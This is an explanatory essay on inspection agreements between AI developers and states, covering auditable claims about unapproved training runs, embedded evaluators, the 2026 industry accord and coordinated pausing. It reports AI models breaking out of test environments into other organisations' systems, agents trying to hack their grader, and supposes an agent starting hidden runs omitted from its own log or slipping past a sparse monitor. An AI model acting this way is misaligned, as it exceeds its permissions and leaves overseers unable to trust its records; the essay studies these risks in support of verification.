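# Inspection agreements between AI developers and states: how they verify practices, and whether they need democratic legitimacy

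## What an inspection agreement is and how one works

In an inspection agreement, one party lets another examine its AI work to check whether it is keeping its stated commitments. The inspected party is usually a frontier developer, meaning a company or state body that builds AI models at or near the highest current capability. The inspectors may come from a government, a rival state, a competing developer or a private evaluator. Some developers already give outside assessors non-public access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that they typically do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees.

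Suppose a developer promises that its AI agents will not start training runs without human approval, and an outsider has to check whether it is keeping that promise. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with software tools, and a training run is a computing job that creates or changes a model. Agents can already do this kind of work. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each chose data, carried out post-training (the training that follows a model's first pass over large amounts of data) and nominated the saved versions they judged best. People ran the platform, capped the resources and could end a session. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) lists starting a training run among the high-stakes actions that inspectors could prevent AI systems from taking.

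### Six steps from promise to response

The commitment is usually a sentence in ordinary language. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes one from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, which in 2024 called for people to explicitly approve and take part in any step by which an AI system copies or improves itself. Many developers could sign this commitment, but nobody could check compliance with it as written, because it doesn't specify which runs count, who may approve them, or whether one approval can cover many runs.

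So the parties need a claim that named evidence could show to be true or false. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, requires four things to be specified before anyone looks at a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Zhao's example is a firm's claim that a person approves every external email, but the method also works for training runs. There, the claim might be that every job above 1,000 chip-hours that an agent submitted in March ran under a permission that specified the code, the data and the amount of computing, and that a named employee had approved the permission beforehand. This claim is narrower than the promise, since agents could train freely below the threshold without making it false, so much of the bargaining in an agreement will be over wording.

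The next step is evidence, and who produced a record matters more than how long it is. The agent logs what it did, a permission server records what people approved, and the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, records what ran. In Zhao's email case, the agent's log contained a confirmation in its chat window, but the permission server's complete log had no matching approval, so the email broke the policy. To be useful, an approval record has to show both that somebody clicked and what they approved. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites a security standard under which the record should include the approver's identity, the time, the parameters of the action and the outcome.

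Zhao also proves that an agent's own log can never establish that the claim is true. The proof compares two possible histories of the month. In one, every run had approval. In the other, the agent also started an unapproved run and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both, and a verdict of "true" would be wrong in the second. Digital signatures do not help, because they authenticate the entries that exist and cannot reveal an entry that nobody wrote. In an experiment that Zhao cites, a tamper-evident log kept by the software running the agent flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

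This result is harder to apply to an AI developer than to a firm's email. Zhao distrusts the agent and the team that runs it, but trusts servers that other teams in the firm control. A foreign government or a sceptical regulator may suspect the whole company, which also owns the scheduler, so the independent record has to come from a source the company doesn't control. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider power meters and other sensors that would show whether a data centre's declared jobs match the work its chips did. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that the developer need not be the only one to hold records of which model ran, which tools it used and which actions it took.

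Access rules determine which of these records the inspector may see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes tiers of access. Generalist auditors would read policies and governance papers through ordinary company systems. Technical evaluators would examine the most sensitive material, such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), in a clean room with no outside network and no way to export data. Scheduler entries and permissions would settle most of the training-run claim, so checking it would require little clean-room access. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo recommends this approach of agreeing on a narrow set of claims and withholding weights, customer data and unrelated details. At the other end of the range is whole-lab inspection, an AI Frontiers proposal to give state inspectors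 physical access and read-only digital access across a developer.

In Zhao's scheme, the inspector can return one of three verdicts at the judgement step: supported, contradicted or undecidable. A single authenticated run with no approval in a complete permission log is enough to contradict the claim, while supporting it requires evidence that covers every run in the period. If the log for one afternoon is missing, the inspector should judge that afternoon's runs undecidable and name the missing record, because the runs may still have been approved.

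Even when the claim about permissions is supported, nothing in the permission server shows that the approver understood the run. Bodkin and colleagues hold that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, and they point to Anthropic's report that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. "Led" here means that a person supervises and approves the output, which does not require understanding it. They propose a separate check in which the staff responsible explain a piece of work to an independent auditor without AI assistance. A developer could pass either this check or the one on permissions and fail the other.

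The last step is the response, which the parties should agree on before anyone finds a breach. Under Bodkin and colleagues' proposed scheme, work on the affected component stops until the team has fixed the failure. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release and must withdraw earlier releases. For ambiguous findings between states, Baker and colleagues list options in rising order of severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of computing clusters, and partial penalties. They also borrow a rule from nuclear non-proliferation that lets inspectors presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate. Without such a rule, a developer with something to hide would do best to refuse inspection.

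### What inspectors can examine

The promise about training runs covers only one of a developer's many activities, each of which leaves its own traces. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole organisation, because risk arises from how digital systems, hardware and governance interact, and because a model can cause harm even if the developer never releases it.

| Object | Records it leaves | Example of a check | Described by |
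|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Chip makers' production and sales records, satellite images, electricity use | Compare the chips sold with the chips declared | AI Frontiers |
| Pre-training (the first pass over large amounts of data) | Records of where data came from, filtering logs, saved versions of the model | Confirm that filters removed known kinds of harmful content | *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* |
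| Post-training | Datasets, training environments, experiment logs | Measure how much capability the model gained | AI Frontiers |
| Internal use of models | Agents' work logs, computing power allotted to internal use | Check how long agents work without a person | AI Frontiers |
| Safety tests | Full reports of simulated attacks, scores on dangerous capabilities | Ask whether testers tried hard enough to draw the capability out | *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* |
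| Security | Access logs, incident reports | Trace how staff handled attacks that nearly succeeded | *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* |
| Staff decisions | Minutes of boards and risk committees, interviews | Look for releases that went ahead over unresolved objections | *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* |

Some of these traces are much harder to hide than others. Chips are physical objects from a concentrated industry, and large data centres draw power that outsiders can measure, but a dataset fits on a drive. Baker and colleagues therefore base their framework on accounting for compute, the processing work done by AI chips, rather than on tracking data or algorithms. But they aim it at activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months do nearly three million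 chip-hours of work, so a method built for that scale may not detect an agent's unapproved job of 1,000 chip-hours. For jobs that small, the inspector depends on logs and people inside the company.

### Who inspects whom

The most familiar kind of inspection agreement is between a government and a developer. The government may rely on law or on a voluntary promise, such as the accord of September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that leading companies promised in that accord to hire external auditors. Developers could also inspect one another. The steps that Rugaber and colleagues list give no company a right to look inside another, and rely instead on internal controls, auditors and board committees. President Trump nevertheless told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other",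 according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

In an agreement between states, a government must prove its own compliance, so it has to bind the companies on its territory. If an inspector finds a forbidden run, the other state must work out whether the company acted alone or with its government's support, a problem that domestic inspection doesn't have. Washington and Beijing agreed on AI safety talks at their May 2026 summit, and the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects worries about intent, access and verification to make those talks harder. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, the Chinese and Western researchers Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) treat turning broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims" as a task for both countries.

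Most working arrangements will probably mix these relations. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a nonprofit (OpenMined), a government body (the UK AI Security Institute) and a developer (Anthropic) ran mutually inspected code on private data without revealing the data to each other. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. It recommends that public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical tests that need inside access to a model, while private firms under public oversight could handle governance and security audits. The paper compares who audits in each industry but does not measure how well the audits work, so the comparison supports this division only by analogy.

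### Verification, evaluation, audit and enforcement

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping a commitment, for example by finding out whether an employee approved a particular training run. Evaluation measures what a model or an organisation is like, for example by giving a model research problems to see how far it gets alone. The two overlap when the commitment is about a capability, as when a developer promises not to release a model that scores above some level on a test of hacking skill.

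That overlap separates AI inspection from much of arms control. Uppsala University (2026) contrasts sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Finding sarin is enough to establish a breach, but an inspector who finds a cluster must still judge whether what it produces is dangerous. A rule about approvals avoids some of this difficulty because an approval either took place or did not, but checking for one doesn't show how dangerous the approved run may be.

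An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, and it may include both verification and evaluation. A company's report on itself can feed an audit but cannot replace one; the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise holds that self-reporting does not remove the need for external checking. Enforcement follows a finding. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies nuclear commitments and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, and Baker and colleagues apply the same division to AI. Verification therefore covers three of the six steps (evidence, access and judgement), and an inspector who does all three well may still have no power to stop a run.

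### Limiting power and democratic control

Power-limiting accountability requires an actor to explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose sanctions if the explanation is poor. These others need not represent the public, and can include courts, insurers, competitors and foreign governments.

Democratic control is the public's power to set the rules and to replace those who apply them, either directly or through representatives. It supports democratic legitimacy, a right to make or apply rules that comes from being fairly authorised by the public and remaining answerable to it.

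Effective inspection and democratic legitimacy do not always go together. Suppose a Chinese inspector in a Californian laboratory finds a large training run that no person approved. China threatens to resume its own training, and to save the agreement, the US government orders the company to stop. The inspector has restrained a powerful developer, but no American voter chose her or can dismiss her. If officials negotiated the rule in private, no voter chose that either. Conversely, a legislature could ban unapproved runs after open debate but fund no inspectors. The rule would have public backing, but nobody would learn when a developer broke it.

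Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could centralise information and power, so inspectors need oversight too.

### Where the positions part

Some people would rely on voluntary agreements between developers and their own government, with outside auditors checking compliance. Others would have developers check one another. AI Frontiers proposes sending inspectors from rival states into the laboratories, while Harack prefers techniques that test compliance without exposing secrets. Whichever approach they favor, people also disagree about whether inspection needs a democratic mandate or whether it is enough that someone can restrain developers and states.

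Researchers disagree about whether inspectors would detect a breach. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about hardware, and expect a determined state to get around chip-based methods until research on them has advanced considerably.

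Another question is whether developers and states will grant inspectors enough access. Harack observes that competition limits what either is willing to reveal. An inspector who sees only the agent's own log faces the same problem as in Zhao's example of two identical histories.

The remaining question is who may authorise the checking. In the training-run case, somebody had to decide that 1,000 chip-hours should be the threshold and that one employee's approval was enough. Those choices determine how much risk other people bear, and inspectors could not tell from even a complete set of scheduler logs who had the right to make them.

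## The case for voluntary agreements between developers and their own government

The main argument for voluntary agreements is that they can start as soon as the parties sign them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that political institutions move too slowly for AI, which could hardly program four years earlier and now does most of the programming at the leading developers. Congress's record so far supports his argument. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that American AI legislation has largely stalled, though Democrats could revive it when they take control of both houses in January 2027.

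The voluntary route has been quicker. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed an accord that included outside audits, and on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month. If they meet that deadline, the auditors will be under contract about three months after the signing, before the new Congress meets.

Such an agreement is also easy to change, though this makes commitments as easy to loosen as to tighten. The signatories promised to meet regularly and update their safety standards as models improve, and it took only one meeting to add the December dates.

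Developers also know things that officials don't. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's wording on hacking to incidents that three signatories had disclosed. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. An official drafting a rule a year earlier would have had little reason to single out test environments. Companies may also share more about their failures with a government they regard as a partner. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president prefers such cooperation to regulation.

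Finally, a voluntary agreement can serve as a trial for a law. The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to codify their commitments over time. If someone outside the companies can tell which parts of the agreement worked, legislators could copy them.

### The accord and its deadlines

The accord is about a page long, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Besides Trump, the signatories were Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits. The first covers monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developer intends.

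None of the four commitments had a date until the White House published a schedule in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out that schedule, which lists SpaceX in place of xAI. The table below matches its dates to the four commitments and adds the evidence an inspector would need.

| Commitment | Date | Evidence that would show it kept | What remains open |
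|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models and keep them from entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | The written standards, logs showing that monitors ran throughout training, and drills in which staff stage a forbidden action to see whether an alarm goes off | Which areas the controls must cover, and when they must be fully working |
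| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that faults are fixed | 31 December 2026 | The team's reporting line, and a dated list of faults and repairs | Whether the team can stop a training run or a release |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026 | A signed contract for the hiring; for the audit itself, a report that states its scope and the records behind it | Who picks the auditor, what the auditor sees, who reads the report, and when the work must finish |
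| An independent board committee that receives the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | Minutes, members' ties to the company, and a record of what executives did afterwards | What makes a member independent, and who prevails if executives disagree |

The external audit matters most for inspection because it is the only commitment that brings in an outsider, but the accord defines it very loosely. The company "partners" with the auditor, so it presumably chooses and pays the firm, and could replace one that asked awkward questions. An audit would satisfy the accord whether the auditor got only policy documents and interviews or got the scheduler logs and permission records that would show whether an agent had started a training run without approval.

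The auditor's reports go to the committee of the company's own board. The signatories expect the four layers to give customers and the public confidence, but they didn't promise to show the reports to either group or to the government. Stan points out that there is also no deadline for finishing an audit.

Another gap is that the auditor must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer sets its monitor to review one in every thousand agent sessions. An auditor who confirms that the monitor does this has to report that the control works, even if the agent started its unapproved run in one of the other 999. To find fault with the setting, the auditor would need a standard from outside the company, but the standards due on 31 January are the companies' own.

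Those standards are also due a month after the companies hire the auditors who will apply them. This order makes some sense, because an auditor hired early can warn a company if a draft standard would be impossible to check. But an auditor who has helped to write a standard is badly placed to criticise it later.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no clear penalties. The White House described the December measures as things the companies "will aim" to do, and nobody has defined the "critical areas" in which the new controls must monitor how models behave (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, is responsible for following up. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).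 It also told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the accord gives it no sanction to back up that warning.

The deadlines make part of the accord checkable in Zhao's sense, because the records and the rule for reaching a verdict are settled in advance. An observer can check whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December by looking at the signed contract. The promise that models will not enter systems in unintended ways cannot yet be checked this way, because the companies have not said which records would count or who decides what was unintended. By February, an observer may therefore be able to confirm that all six companies met every deadline without knowing whether any of their controls work.

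### Testing models before release

A separate group of agreements lets the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, test the models themselves. *Trump ai executive order* (techyes, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share their models in 2024, under President Biden, and that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release review in May 2026. The accounting firm EY dates the announcement of the newer agreements to 5 May. The signatories of the September accord include Meta, which isn't among these five developers, but not Microsoft.

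Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, turned these separate deals into a general policy. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) explains that developers may voluntarily give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before wider release. The Next Web reports that the order also directs agencies to develop tests of models' cybersecurity abilities and sets up a clearinghouse to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Early access and the clearinghouse could work well together, because if testing shows that a model can find flaws in widely used software, defenders have some time to fix them before attackers can use the same model.

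The developer decides how long before release to share its model, up to a maximum of 30 days, so a company that shares it two days before release has still taken part. An earlier draft was stricter, though accounts of it differ. According to The Next Web, the draft included a mandatory 90-day review and a formal power of evaluation, which were replaced by a voluntary 30-day window and a collaborative framework. techyes, citing the New York Times, describes the draft as voluntary too, with companies sharing models between 14 and 90 days before release. By that account, the final version dropped the 14-day minimum but didn't remove any power to compel companies. According to Fortune (2026), Trump had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked the text, and told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

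The order explicitly states that it does not create mandatory licensing. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the framework gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discusses these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which treats the result as licensing in practice.

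Developers do not legally need a licence to sell a model. But a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best models for nineteen days has good reason to give officials its next model early and wait until they indicate that they have no objection. If every developer reasons this way, the government gets the main effect of a licensing law without passing one.

The disclaimer still has some effect. A developer that releases a model without showing it to CAISI breaks no rule in the order, and officials who want to stop the release must use some other authority, as they did in June. One forced withdrawal and one requested limit are also weak evidence of a settled practice. Showing how voluntary the system is would take more cases, particularly one in which a developer declined early testing and released its model without trouble.

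Outsiders would struggle to learn of such a case. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Licence applicants can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. Under an unpublished framework, a developer has no public rule to cite in its defence, and outsiders cannot judge whether officials treat companies alike.

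### Embedded evaluators

Both the accord and the testing agreements give outsiders a limited view. An auditor assesses the controls a company has built, and a government tester receives a nearly finished model. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes placing outsiders inside the company while the work is going on.

Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down. First, AI has advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense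 to him because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, so an extra year or two would be useful.

He uses "pacing" to mean limiting the speed of development so that companies have time to make their models safe and outside evaluators have time to confirm it. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. In the second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They will need government support for this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

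Embedded evaluators come first because the other steps depend on them. A promise to go slowly means little if nobody can check it. The evaluators would work for a third party such as METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and have continuing access close to an employee's. Amodei would have them verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models.

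An embedded evaluator could more easily notice the unapproved training run than an ordinary auditor could. An auditor who arrives in April to examine March receives the records the company has gathered for the visit. An embedded evaluator could open the job scheduler on the day of the run, notice an unfamiliar job and ask the nearest engineer who had approved it. The company has less opportunity to choose what the evaluator sees, and the evaluator doesn't need to know which record to request.

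Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits, "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Ball (2026) highlights this sentence in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* and takes it to show that a report can be long without being complete. The admission is also the best argument for embedded evaluators, since a longer report from the same company would not solve the problem.

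Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes station supervisors among a bank's employees. The comparison supports the idea that an outsider can work inside a company for years without stopping its business. It is weaker on independence, because a bank supervisor works for a public authority and the bank can't remove her. An embedded evaluator who comes by invitation may worry about being invited back, unless the contract protects her access and her right to publish.

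In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for competitors. Nolan (2026) describes their access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The evaluators had started work by the end of November, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He presents this and other voluntary steps as showing that Anthropic believes in the rules it wants for everyone, and he hopes to formalise these steps over time.

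The second essay sets out those rules as five principles for federal legislation. The law would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and auditing, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would pace the development of frontier models more generally. The principles on evaluators and speed go well beyond the accord, which a company can satisfy with a periodic audit and which doesn't limit how fast a company may proceed.

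Amodei regards the five principles as a minimum. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from him in which he wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas and opposes any rule that would protect a company from lawsuits merely because it had complied with the statute. Immunity for passing an audit would give a company a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor, while the risk of being sued for carelessness gives it more reason to want an auditor who finds faults before they lead to a lawsuit.

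### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that companies should not police themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives push developers into a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public. A company in that position may sincerely want to slow down and still prefer rules that preserve its lead.

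The objection gained force on the day of the signing, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's first two layers can't prevent this, because executives who ignore their engineers can also ignore an internal team. Defenders can answer that the other two layers exist for this situation, since an auditor can take a warning directly to the directors. That would work if the auditor sees the warning and the directors are willing to act on it, but the accord ensures neither.

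Amodei answers that competition can also push standards up, in what he calls a race to the top. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in. He also calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and points out that a company racing to lead on safety is also racing to build superintelligence. The only evidence for the effect here is Amodei's account of his own recruits. Recruitment also gives a company little reason to adopt a practice that would delay its best model by six months.

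The accord's supporters disagree about how much it settles. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and treated the matter as largely settled. Basu reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". According to Stanton, Amodei also warns in his second essay against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves. The arguments from speed and flexibility support Amodei's position much better than Sacks's, because they show why a government might begin with a voluntary agreement but give no reason to stop there once a legislature is ready to act.

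The accord's terms are vague, as critics say, but its defenders can reply that the parties are able to fill the gaps faster than a legislature could. The December schedule, which the parties agreed nine weeks after signing, is some evidence for this, though it fixed the dates that are easiest to meet. It is harder to settle how much access the auditor gets and when the controls must work, and the companies will have little reason to accept strict terms that bind only them.

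There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. Publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers, and a developer that knew the test in detail could train its model to pass. These risks justify withholding test questions and unfixed vulnerabilities, but they don't justify withholding which models the framework covers, who makes the decisions or how often developers have declined to take part, because a government could publish all of that without revealing any tests.

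The last objection is that large firms may capture the process. The six signatories will write their own internal standards and meet to agree on best practices, and they now communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Faisal. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's Brockman, who signed the accord, gave US$25 million with his wife in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The same report cites a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The accord addresses the worry about harm but doesn't cover slowing development.

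Donations do not prove that anyone bought the terms, and defenders can reply that a safety agreement has to include the companies whose models are dangerous. The accord also puts no burden on smaller competitors, whereas a licensing law might shut them out. The June action against Anthropic could show that the government is prepared to act against a leading company, but it could also reflect political hostility. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman of Trump's movement, and his company had to withdraw its models, while OpenAI received a request. Differences between the models may explain this, but neither Anthropic's customers nor the public can check while the criteria are secret.

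## The case for developers checking one another

A developer's agreement with its own government gives it no assurance about its competitors. In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called on all AI developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to a collective-action problem, since no company could be confident that the others would pause too.

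The table below shows the problem for two developers, using invented numbers. Each cell gives the value of the outcome, counting both profit and safety, first to developer A and then to developer B.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Developers A and B each get a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, so both prefer joint restraint. But A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race.

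Now suppose that each developer can inspect the other and will start racing if it catches the other racing. A developer that cheats gets 4 if its rival fails to notice and 1 if its rival catches it early. If the chance of early detection is *d*, cheating is worth 4 − 3*d* on average, which is less than the 3 from restraint once *d* exceeds one third. Inspections could therefore miss almost two thirds of cheating and still make it a losing choice. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, though, *d* would have to exceed seven ninths, or about 78%. The rival also has to detect the cheating before the lead is too large to close, so finding a secret training run months after it finished would be little help.

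A developer that worried more about safety might value the outcomes differently and put racing alone at 2, below joint restraint. It would hold back whenever it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same, so inspection could work just by reassuring it. For inspection to work on a developer that puts racing alone at 4, that developer must also expect a response if it cheats. Outsiders cannot see which value a company holds, and one that puts racing alone at 4 has good reason to claim it prefers joint restraint.

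In this example, the response to cheating is to resume the race, which also harms everyone outside the two companies. A penalty that fell only on the cheater would be better for the public, but two competitors have no obvious way to impose one on each other.

### Anthropic's offer to slow down

In *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American dates to 4 June 2026, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The company does not promise to do so, and its offer depends on verification systems that it says it will help build.

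The essay's evidence on AI research helps explain the offer, but it also shows why rivals might not keep to such an agreement. In one recurring test, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Anthropic's models improved from about a threefold speedup in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speedups of real training. Still, if AI does much of the work of building AI, a developer that carries on in secret can use each model to build the next, and its lead may keep growing. In the table, that raises the value of racing alone, so an agreement needs a higher chance of detection.

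In its essay, Anthropic says a pause would be meaningful only if several well-resourced developers in more than one country agreed to stop under the same conditions, and each could verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates, which the essay leaves open.

The unapproved training run shows why the agreement should define what starts and ends a pause. The trigger might be any run above 1,000 chip-hours that an agent starts without permission. Someone would then have to decide whether a run counts if an engineer approved it an hour after it began. If the agreement didn't say what ends the pause, the company losing the most money would soon decide that the danger had passed, while a company that was behind its competitors might find reasons to prolong the pause.

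Anthropic doubts that verification will be easy, because training runs use general-purpose inputs and are much easier to hide than missile silos. Arms-control regimes such as the one for intermediate-range missiles took decades to build. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mainly change which company leads.

In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he supports slowing it down. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that developers can build it safely. The essay is compatible with the June offer if he thinks nobody can meet the offer's conditions. But a competitor deciding whether to rely on the offer would want to know whether it still includes a temporary pause.

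### The coordinated pausing scheme

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already designed a scheme with a trigger and a way to end the pause. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses the development and deployment of similar models.
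3. The other developers receive notice and pause their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, investigates the cause and puts safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Unlike the Future of Life Institute's letter, this scheme stops work only when a model fails a test. The pause would be very broad, since developers would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and withhold related research from publication. Alaga and Schuett leave open what score counts as a failure and what makes two models similar. A developer with a different architecture could argue that a rival's failure was irrelevant to its own model, and the scheme has no criterion for settling the dispute.

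By default, compliance depends on goodwill. Alaga and Schuett suggest adding whistleblower programmes, or giving a third party the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings. They also consider having developers scrutinise one another, but cite a survey of 51 experts that found little support for the idea. 93% of those surveyed agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

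An engineer who schedules training runs at one developer would know where to look for a hidden run at a rival, and her employer would want her to find it. But she could also tell her employer about the rival's methods, or raise a false alarm to slow the rival down. Alaga and Schuett describe an alternative, a mutual auditor, which is a single organisation that tests several developers' models and notifies all of them when one fails. This keeps competitors out of each other's systems, but requires them to trust an auditor that has less at stake than they do.

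A pause would be harder to observe than it sounds. Alaga and Schuett pass on advice that developers should plan how to use idle chips for other projects. This makes commercial sense, but a data centre's electricity use might then barely change, so the auditor would need to know which jobs the chips were running.

### Pretraining loss as a common limit

Tests for dangerous capabilities can miss dangers nobody thought to test for, so Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a more general measure based on how well a model predicts text.

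During pretraining, a model reads text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict each token from those before it. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the overall loss is the average across all tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, *e* raised to the power of the loss, so this model would have a perplexity of 2.

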